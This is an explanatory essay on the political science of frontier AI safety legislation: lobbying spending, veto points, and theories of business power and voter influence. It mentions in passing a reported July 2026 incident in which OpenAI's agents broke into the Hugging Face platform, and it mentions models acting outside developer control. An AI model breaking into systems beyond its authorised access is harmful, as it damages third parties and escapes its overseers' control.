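# What Decides Which Frontier AI Safety Rules Become Law: Industry, Public Opinion or Elites

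## The question, the rules at stake and how influence is measured

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties aimed at severe risks from the most capable AI models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and a model acting outside its developer's control. The duties apply mainly to frontier developers, the few companies that train those models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, legislators in American states, Congress and the European Union have proposed many such rules but enacted few. Frontier AI is a new case in a decades-old dispute among political scientists over whether organised business, voters or small elites decide which proposals become law.

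In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October 2026, two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government does too little to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Support stays high when pollsters ask about specific rules. In a July survey, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% backed mandatory disclosure of safety-test results, 89% independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% federal authority to block a risky system. Yet Congress has enacted no frontier AI safety rule. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported. The binding American rules are state laws,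 chiefly those of California and New York.

Developers also disagree among themselves, and the camps shift from one rule to the next. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would free developers from liability even where a model causes death or serious injury to 100 or more people, while Anthropic opposed it (Fortune, 2026). Both companies supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits, but a trade organisation for other AI companies opposed it, according to a news story reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". The industry therefore often has no single position, which is useful for anyone trying to work out how much lobbying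 matters.

### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), compared nine American, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026. Most of what legislators have fought over falls under six headings.

1. A published safety plan. The developer sets out how it assesses severe risks, how it will reduce them and how it secures its models, then publishes the document, usually with redactions. Leading companies were already publishing some of this by choice in mid-2025, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, pointed out, so the legal duty largely removes the choice.
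2. Incident reporting. The developer must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Deadlines run from 24 hours, where someone's life is in imminent danger, to 15 days.
3. Whistleblower protection. The developer may not punish employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, and it may have to give them an anonymous channel.
4. Outside audit. An independent body checks the developer's work. OpenAI separates two jobs here: a compliance audit asks whether the company kept to its own plan and to the law, while a technical evaluation examines the evidence that the model is safe.
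5. Liability. The developer pays for harm its model causes. Bills can move this in either direction. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have added liability for the gravest harms, and SB 3444 would have taken it away.
6. Power to suspend a model. A regulator or court can block a release or order a halt.

The order is rough because a rule's wording matters as much as its heading. For example, two bills contain the last item, a "power to block", but a developer could accept one and fight the other. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR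 Act would instead require approval before any advanced model is released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The two leading companies also want different versions of the rules. In proposals to California's governor in October 2026, Anthropic asked that the state's attorney general be able to seek a court-ordered suspension, and OpenAI asked that developers be required to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the two proposals.

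### Where a rule can change or stop

Until a legislator with some standing decides that frontier AI deserves a bill and puts it on the agenda, there is no vote and no record of who prevailed. The choice of forum can also matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

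Drafting comes next, a stage most voters never learn about, and it favours people who can supply bill text. Anthropic, for example, gave its draft bill to a few congressional offices that were already working on the subject.

A bill then goes through committees and floor votes, normally in two chambers. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that the sponsor withdrew it. The two versions are compatible, but the difference matters when counting defeats, because a withdrawn bill has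 no losing vote to count.

A governor or president can sign or veto a bill, and can sometimes negotiate changes to it first. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of December to negotiate changes with its sponsors.

Legislators can amend a law after it is signed. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act (a broader law, not a frontier rule), and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". At the last stage, enforcement, an agency with little staff or little interest can fail to apply a strict law, and officials often fill in details that legislators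 left open. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, states its frontier duties broadly and leaves the specific measures to a code of practice.

Presidents can also act outside this sequence. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has, without a new statute, given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A count of laws alone would not include this deadline.

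Political scientists call each stage at which someone can stop a bill a veto point. A bill has to get through all of them to become law, so opponents need to win at only one. Suppose a bill has an 80% chance of passing each of five veto points (a committee and a floor vote in both chambers, then a signature). If the chances are independent, it becomes law about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In practice they are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at every stage, but having more veto points still makes passage less likely. The result is status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to leave policy where it is.

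An industry trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (under 12%) were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models. Because nearly nine in ten AI bills fail, a frontier bill's opponents may have had little to do with its failure. Enacting bills will also be difficult in the new Congress. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and a large House majority, but they will be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a Republican president's veto.

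Status quo bias can also protect regulation. Once a state has a law, an industry that wants Congress to override it (preemption) must clear every veto point. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left those laws in force.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation is that organised business decides, because firms and their trade associations have the money, staff and expertise to press their case at every stage. On this view, business would be strongest when nearly all the firms that take a position take the same one, which is called business unity. If developers disagreed, either the better-organised camp would win or only the duties that most firms can tolerate would survive. Scholars call this biased pluralism, meaning that policy is a contest among organised groups in which business is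 over-represented.

The second is that voters decide, provided they care enough about the issue for politicians to fear them. This depends on salience, the weight voters give an issue compared with others. Salience is separate from which side voters take, since someone can favour strict AI rules in a survey without ever basing a vote on them. On this account, rules should pass where salience is high, even against a united industry, and stall where it is low. A split among developers should matter little. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls the low-salience condition "quiet politics", where organised interests and experts have the advantage.

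The third possibility is that small elites decide. These could be economic elites, who are individuals with high income or wealth, or policy elites, who are the officials, scientists, executives, donors and advisers whose positions give them direct access to a decision. If this is right, then when developers disagree, the outcome should favor whichever side has persuaded the people in the key posts, so the same disagreement could lead to a law in one state and a veto in another.

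These explanations overlap in practice. When the head of an AI company talks to a president, he is a firm's representative, a very rich man and a technical adviser, so his success fits the industry and elite explanations equally well. When a governor signs a bill because she expects voters to punish a veto, public opinion has influenced her, but from outside it looks like an elite's own decision. Industry support for a law also doesn't establish regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, because an endorsement doesn't show that the public is worse off.

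### Why winning is not influence

A hypothetical legislature takes up ten AI bills. The public and industry agree on eight, wanting five passed and three stopped. Of the other two, industry wants only the first passed and the public wants only the second. Lawmakers follow industry on all ten.

The public has now got its way on eight of the ten bills without influencing any of them, because each result would have been the same if public opinion had been reversed.

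All six bills that industry favoured passed, whether the public liked them or not, and all four that it opposed failed. Looking only at public opinion would hide this pattern. The public favoured six of the bills, and five of those passed (83%). It opposed four, and one of those passed (25%). That gap of 58 percentage points makes the legislature look responsive to the public, but it disappears when industry's position is held fixed. Independent influence is the effect of one actor's preferences on the outcome when the preferences of the others stay the same. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to estimate it statistically for nearly 1,800 proposed American policy changes.

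Only the two bills in the example on which industry and the public disagreed help show which side lawmakers followed. If lawmakers had followed the public every time, the other eight results would have been the same, and industry would have been the side whose 80% success rate overstated its influence. Frontier AI has produced only a handful of laws, so informative cases are scarce and one unusual bill can change the conclusion. Splits among developers help because they let an observer compare bills on which industry's position differs while public opinion stays roughly the same.

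The method also assumes that the observer knows what each side wants, and public statements are a poor guide to that. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI came round to California's frontier law only once it was fairly clear that the bill would pass. Counting this as a win for OpenAI would credit the company with a result it had merely accepted. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that the company's draft bill leaves out some things it would like to see in law. Companies, legislators and advocacy groups all ask for what they think they can get. An actor strong enough to keep an idea off the agenda may never need to state a position.

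### Passage and content

Whether a law passes and what it contains are separate outcomes, and different actors may control them. CSIS found that bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they move through the legislative process. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included outside audits, whistleblower protections and a bar on deploying high-risk models, but the signed law requires none of them. Recording the act simply as "passed" would count it as a full win for its supporters, while assessing the six duties one at a time gives a much more mixed result.

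Public opinion alone doesn't explain that pattern. In Verasight's survey, 80% of respondents supported a power to block a system, nearly as many as the 89% who supported disclosure. Several state laws and bills include disclosure duties, but CSIS found that mandatory shutdown had not become law anywhere as of June 2026. CSIS attributes the removal of provisions largely to industry opposition. That is plausible given who objected, but it is partly an inference, because sponsors sometimes include a demand so they can trade it away, and some provisions were also criticized on their merits.

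Survey answers are a weak measure of what the public wants a law to contain. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults in a Gallup survey would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, but Gallup did not ask which rules. A majority like that can push a legislature to pass some law, but legislators can learn very little from it about whether the deadline for reporting an incident should be 72 hours or 15 days.

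Scope is the part of a rule's content that voters are least likely to notice. California's law applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and have at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two in May 2026. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would extend the same duties from three models to about eighteen, but no US opinion poll includes a question about this choice.

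## The case that organised business decides

The case that business decides which rules become law starts from a difference in stakes. When a legislature chooses between two compute thresholds, the companies whose models fall between them have good reason to care which one it picks, and they can pay lawyers to argue about it. Almost everyone else has too little at stake to justify learning what a floating-point operation is.

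### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people in large groups have little incentive to campaign for laws that would benefit them. When a law changes, everyone it affects gets the result, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Each person therefore weighs the time and money needed to campaign against their own share of the gain, which is tiny in a group of millions.

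Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $100 million and would be worth a total of $2 billion to 260 million adults, or about $7.70 each. Either side can shift the odds of passage by ten percentage points with a $5 million campaign. That shift is worth $10 million to the developer, so the developer will pay for the campaign alone. It is worth $200 million to the adults together, twenty times as much, but only 77 cents to each of them, so no ordinary citizen will pay for the campaign alone. In general, someone with a stake *v* will pay the whole cost *C* of a campaign that shifts the odds by Δ if Δ × *v* is greater than *C*.

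Olson thought large groups could organise only if they compelled members to contribute, as a union with compulsory dues does, or offered them a private benefit in return, such as cheap insurance. Many AI safety groups do neither and rely on a few wealthy donors. They are a partial exception to Olson's argument, though they leave the public's side of the debate to people who are not typical of the public.

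### What an industry can get from regulation

George Stigler, also an economist, argued that industries use this advantage to obtain regulation as well as to block it. He concluded in a 1971 article that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, industries give politicians votes and money in return for regulation such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or fixed prices. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railroads ran short hauls that trucks could compete for.

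AI developers make requests of this kind too. OpenAI lobbied the federal government between July and September 2026 on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Such protection would let developers warn one another about an attack. Depending on its wording, it could also let them coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

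Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. In his model a politician sets a price *p* to maximise political support *M*, which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit π. The politician stops where the support lost by raising the price a little equals the support gained from the extra profit:

−M_p = M_π × π′(p)

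At the price a monopolist would choose, π′(p) is zero, so a small price cut costs the industry almost no profit and pleases consumers. The politician therefore always sets the price below the monopoly price.

The same reasoning applies to how strict a safety rule is. If developers already publish safety plans, requiring them to do so adds very little burden and earns the politician some credit with voters. Each stricter duty burdens developers more, and at some point the politician loses more support than they gain. Peltzman's version therefore predicts that laws will mostly require what the leading firms already do. Voters also have some influence in this version, since that point moves toward stricter rules if they start to care more.

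### Where frontier AI rules sit in Wilson's grid

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that one theory could explain all regulation. He sorted policies into a grid by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many, and expected different politics in each cell. The AI examples here are additions to his grid.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
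|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: an audit duty that some developers can meet easily and their rivals cannot | Client politics: a liability shield for developers, such as Illinois's SB 3444 |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: safety plans, incident reports, a power to suspend models | Majoritarian politics: a public AI testing institute funded from general taxes |

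Most frontier AI safety rules belong in the lower left of Wilson's grid, because a few companies bear the cost and the whole population shares any reduction in risk. Business should therefore usually win by default. Wilson called this cell entrepreneurial because such a rule needs someone to take up the cause and make a diffuse danger vivid, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Because these people sometimes succeed, Wilson's grid is a weaker form of the business view than Stigler's theory.

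Amendments can also change which groups have a concentrated interest in passing a bill. Requiring an outside audit gives auditing firms such an interest, and adding a liability shield gives developers one.

### Influence without lobbying

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) argues that business has power over government even without lobbying. In a market economy, private executives decide whether to build a factory or hire workers, and governments cannot order them to. Officials need the jobs and tax revenue, so they have to offer inducements. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, companies invest less and voters blame the government, even though no company made a threat. Officials who expect this will avoid the rule.

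AI gives officials plenty of reasons for this worry. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers train on, grew in market value from about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to nearly $6 trillion, Infobae reports. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), also calls the industry an "infrastructure build-out like telecoms or power".

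Lindblom's argument explains why governments are generally considerate toward business. It explains much less well why one rule passes and another fails, because a government's dependence on investment barely changes from one bill to the next. California depended on its AI companies both when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and when he signed a different frontier law a year later. Companies can also depend on governments. The US government used export controls in June 2026 to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relayed the Financial Times.

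### Keeping the audience small

E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), compared politics to a street fight that the crowd may join. The result depends on how many people join and who they are, which he called the scope of conflict. The losing side therefore tries to draw more people in, and the winning side tries to keep them out. An industry that does well in a committee room should want the decision to stay there. In July 2026 PYMNTS described AI regulation as advancing "through committees, consultations and comment periods rather than a single sweeping federal rule". A company with a policy staff has an obvious advantage in that kind of process. The industry's super PACs fit this strategy poorly, because election advertising widens the audience.

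Culpepper tested a related idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), mainly by studying the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A hostile takeover can cost thousands of people their jobs, yet few voters follow the rules, and parties and legislatures largely stayed out of the issue. In each country, the rules ended up close to what organised managers wanted. Culpepper attributed this to the managers' lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference to their expertise, and he gave campaign donations much less weight. He contrasted takeovers with executive pay, which made headlines and where managers had much less control over what governments did.

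Culpepper argues that business loses when an issue gets enough public attention that politicians expect voters to reward them for defying business. Expertise then loses much of its value because parties are competing for votes and journalists are looking for a conflict to report. The attention also has to last, since a legislator who expects voters to forget by the next election gains little from fighting an industry.

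Voters may follow whether a frontier AI bill passes but ignore its wording. If Culpepper is right that business has more influence where voters pay less attention, companies should have more control over a bill's definitions, thresholds and deadlines than over whether it passes.

### Why a developer might want a rule

A firm may support a costly rule because it costs competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If a rule raises rivals' costs, the market price tends to rise, and a firm gains if the price rises by more than its own costs do. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. A company that already does the required work pays almost nothing extra, whatever its size.

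The theory predicts that developers will back duties they already meet and their competitors do not, and resist duties that would disrupt how they do business. Developers that publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) should be especially hostile to a shutdown duty, since they cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit bill, SB 315, while a trade organisation for other AI companies opposed it, a split that seems to fit the prediction.

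California's law fits less well, because its revenue threshold spares the start-ups that a large company would supposedly want to burden. The targets would have to be other giants such as Meta or xAI. A licensing system would be more of a barrier to newcomers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay critical of central AI regulators, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, though they have often turned existing regulations to their advantage.

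A simpler explanation for a developer's support is that its leaders believe the rule is needed. Belief and self-interest are hard to tell apart when the rule requires only what the company already does. Anthropic's request for court-ordered suspensions in California is better evidence of belief, because a court could use that power against Anthropic, but the risk to the company would be small if the legal threshold were high enough.

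### How AI companies try to influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what captured policy would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned information management, including what companies choose to tell the government. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

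These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it works. The paper also came out before any American state had enacted a frontier AI law. Still, more experts mentioned agenda-setting than any other channel, which is notable because agenda-setting leaves fewer traces than lobbying.

The experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Dickinson, by contrast, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the largest companies, and he would rather leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. Each account of capture is coherent on its own, but someone who uses both can count a strict law, a weak law or no law at all as proof that industry got its way.

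Companies' written submissions to federal agencies are easier to study than their private conversations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They removed more than 10,000 that were too short to contain much, about 80% of them from individuals, and analysed 2,664 after further exclusions. Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations, although they should have supplied the most if industry captures regulators by flooding them with technical information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as individual businesses did.

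The result weakens one account of capture but is little evidence for or against the others, because a company that built the model in question may persuade an agency without citing anybody. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They also found that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which may reflect a division of labour.

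Earlier findings conflict on whether comments change rules at all. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's later analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited comments, they did not change the binding text.

### What the companies spend in Washington

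Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for January to March. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for the same months, based on the disclosures. Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026) lists Meta's and Nvidia's figures and credits them to the campaign group Issue One. The April to June figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and, for Meta, from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

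| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $3.5 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying from July to September, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each company, according to Infobae. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its totals are not strictly comparable with the other two companies' totals.

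The companies pay for access as well as advocacy. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for these four companies plus Alphabet and Microsoft in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Three of the seven lobbyists in Anthropic's first-quarter filing had held government posts. One had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

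Very little of this spending can be tied to frontier AI safety rules. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers export controls, children's online safety, military AI, energy, health care and jobs as well as AI legislation and oversight, and filers report a single total for all issues. Meta, by far the largest spender, is also a social media company with many other interests in Congress.

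### Does lobbying change the outcome?

Lobbying disclosures show that companies are trying to influence policy. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they do not show whether a company changed a decision or which provisions of a listed bill it supported.

The prospect of new rules can also cause lobbying, because companies lobby harder when they feel threatened. OpenAI's talks with officials about cybersecurity testing followed the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If threats drive spending, lobbying and new rules may increase together even when all the money goes toward weakening the rules.

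Companies' spending may also cancel out. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and the two were on opposite sides over Illinois's liability shield. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed lobbying on a wide range of Washington issues, found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success.

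Individual policy wins are also ambiguous evidence of industry influence. Nvidia won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped defence bill provisions that would have restricted such sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Both results suited Nvidia, but officials who already favoured exports might have made the same choices without its lobbying.

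Defenders of the business view can reply that lobbying's main effect is to keep rules from ever appearing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues this in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. She acknowledges that industry clearly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws, but says that little else changed and credits lobbying for the government's preference for informal signals over binding rules. She may well be right, but status quo bias would keep most rules from appearing even without lobbying. Changes to a bill's text are better evidence of influence, especially if a company asked for a specific deletion and the sponsor then made it.

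### What would count against the business view

If organised business decides which rules become law, rules requiring safety plans and incident reports should pass first, since the leading companies already do much of what these rules require. Aud
requirements should follow once those companies are willing to be audited. Broad liability, approval before release and a power to suspend models should come last or never. The American laws enacted up to mid-2026 fit this order reasonably well.

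The fit between law and existing practice is weaker evidence for the business view than it looks. Legislators also copy existing practice because they know companies can do it, and companies sometimes adopt a practice because they expect a law. A harder test is a duty that developers do not already perform and that nearly all of them oppose. If it became law while few voters were paying attention, that would be strong evidence against the business view. If it passed under intense public attention, the evidence would be weaker, because Culpepper's version of the view allows for that, consistent with Mark Smith's research on united business.

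The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws is evidence against the claim that the industry gets what it most wants, although status quo bias worked against the industry in that case. The most useful comparison would look at two states that consider the same duty while developers' positions stay the same. If only one state enacts it, developers' preferences cannot explain the difference.

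## The case that voters decide when an issue is prominent

Only voters can remove a legislator from office, a power that companies lack even when they hire lobbyists. The median voter theorem, which the economists Duncan Black and Anthony Downs developed in the 1940s and 1950s, shows that under certain conditions the threat of losing office makes politicians adopt whatever the voter in the middle wants.

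Suppose five voters want developers to report serious incidents within 1, 3, 7, 15 and 30 days respectively, and each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own deadline. A candidate who proposes 15 days loses to one who proposes 7, because the voters who want 1, 3 and 7 days all prefer 7. A candidate who proposes 3 days also loses to one who proposes 7. Both candidates therefore end up proposing 7, the median. In general, at least half of voters want the median or less, so no proposal above the median can beat it, and the same reasoning applies to proposals below it.

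Neither developers' money nor salience is a factor in this argument. The answer would still be 7 days no matter how much the voter who wants 30 cares about the issue. John Matsusaka of the University of Southern California points out that on a yes-or-no question, the median citizen wants what the majority wants.

The theorem assumes that the options lie on a single line, that each voter's support falls steadily with distance from their favourite option, that everyone votes and knows what the candidates propose, and that candidates only want to win. Most of these assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. Someone who wants the government to have the power to halt dangerous models might prefer no law at all to a weak disclosure law that lets Congress move on, so their support has two peaks. Voters also have to choose candidates on AI, taxes, abortion and other issues all at once. If the theorem described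 American government well, Congress would already have enacted the mandatory disclosure that 89% of Verasight's respondents backed.

### Opinions that an opponent could stir up

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold set out a more defensible version in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He assumed that legislators care intensely about re-election and that most citizens ignore most bills. A citizen who has never heard of a bill can still have a "potential preference", the opinion they would form if someone told them about it. Legislators estimate how many people might react, in which direction and how strongly, and how likely anyone is to provoke that reaction.

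Suppose a legislator who votes against an audit bill would lose 3% of the vote if an opponent advertised the fact, and the chance of an opponent doing so is one in ten. The expected loss is 0.3% of the vote, which a friendly donor's support could easily outweigh. If a serious incident raises the chance to six in ten without changing anyone's mind about audits, the expected loss rises to 1.8%.

Arnold thought citizens were more likely to react when a policy's effects were large, quick and close to home, and when an articulate complainer drew attention to them, according to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book. AI has many articulate critics, but severe risks meet the other conditions poorly because most of the harm is still hypothetical. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face hit a company that few voters use. The risks to a child who confides in a chatbot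 are much easier for a parent to understand.

Legislators can also hide a risky vote, for example inside an omnibus bill, so that voters can't trace its effects back to them. Putting the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill looks like this tactic, but opponents publicised it anyway.

Arnold's theory is hard to test because legislators who successfully anticipate voters' reactions leave little evidence of doing so. A legislator who backs a popular bill out of fear of voters looks the same as one who agrees with it.

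### How often policy follows opinion

One way to test whether opinion influences policy is to check whether policy changes after opinion does. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American policy with changes in the answers to survey questions repeated between 1935 and 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American politics is responsive throughout.

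The fact that opinion changed before policy supports their case but doesn't prove it, because a war or a scandal can change voters' minds first and legislators' minds soon afterwards without either group influencing the other. Page himself later co-wrote the study with Gilens that found average citizens have little independent influence on policy.

Voters can only keep politicians in line if they notice what politicians do. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested this with a simple model. People may have no exact level of spending in mind, but they can say whether they want more or less than they are getting. If *P\** is the level the public prefers and *P* is actual policy, its demand for more, *R*, is the difference between them. Changes in demand are therefore:

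ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

When policy moves toward what the public wants, demand for further change should fall, much as a thermostat shuts off the heat once the room is warm.

Wlezien measured *R*, or net support for more spending, as the share of Americans who said the government spent too little on something minus the share who said it spent too much. For defence, he used dislike of the Soviet Union to track changes in how much spending people wanted. From 1977 to 1991, a 1% rise in defence appropriations after inflation lowered net support by about 2.7 percentage points. For social programmes the drop was only 0.18 points, and people responded mostly to the total for five programmes rather than to each programme's budget. Wlezien attributed this to scarcer news about individual budgets.

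This shows that the public responds to policy, which gives politicians a reason to follow the public but doesn't show that they do. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien studied both how the public responds to policy and how policy responds to the public in the United States, Britain and Canada. They expected the strength of each response to depend on how prominent the issue was and on political institutions. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports that Soroka and Wlezien also found that television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, including people who follow politics loosely.

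The October 2026 poll on whether Washington does too little to regulate AI measured this kind of relative demand. If people treat AI regulation as a single issue, as they treated social spending, a well-publicised law on children's chatbots could also reduce demand for frontier rules, even if it did nothing about severe risks. This is speculative. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue that the thermostat applies only to partisan issues, and most Republicans agreed with the majority in that poll, so it may not apply to AI regulation.

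Neither approach says how often the majority actually gets its way. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tackled that question in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), which covered 39 policies across the American states. Few polls interview enough people in Wyoming to say what Wyoming wants, so they used a technique called multilevel regression and poststratification. It uses national surveys to estimate opinion in each demographic group in each state, then weights the groups by their share of the population:

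state support = Σ (group's share of the state × estimated support in that group)

Higher support made a state more likely to have a policy, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both can be true. If states adopted a policy only once 65% of people wanted it, more support would still make adoption more likely, but policy would go against the majority in every state with support between 50% and 65%. Salience was among the strongest influences on whether policy matched the majority's view, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven prominent health and immigration policies, found some improvement in how often policy and majority opinion matched. It also found that states were more likely to bring policy into line with the majority when that majority was large.

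Half is a poor score, because coin flips would do as well on yes-or-no policies. Matsusaka (2025) cites several studies with similar results. It examines laws that citizens forced onto the ballot by collecting signatures, so each district's vote shows what its majority wanted without a survey. An earlier draft, Matsusaka (2024), covers 4,094 roll-call votes on 32 laws in nine states. Legislators sided with their district's majority in only 66% of those votes, even though somebody had cared enough about each law to petition against it.

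For frontier AI, this evidence suggests that low salience and the number of veto points are more likely than weak public support to be holding bills back. Majorities as large as those in Verasight's survey would exceed almost any threshold that Lax and Phillips' results imply, at least if they held up during a campaign against the bill.

### Turning support into pressure

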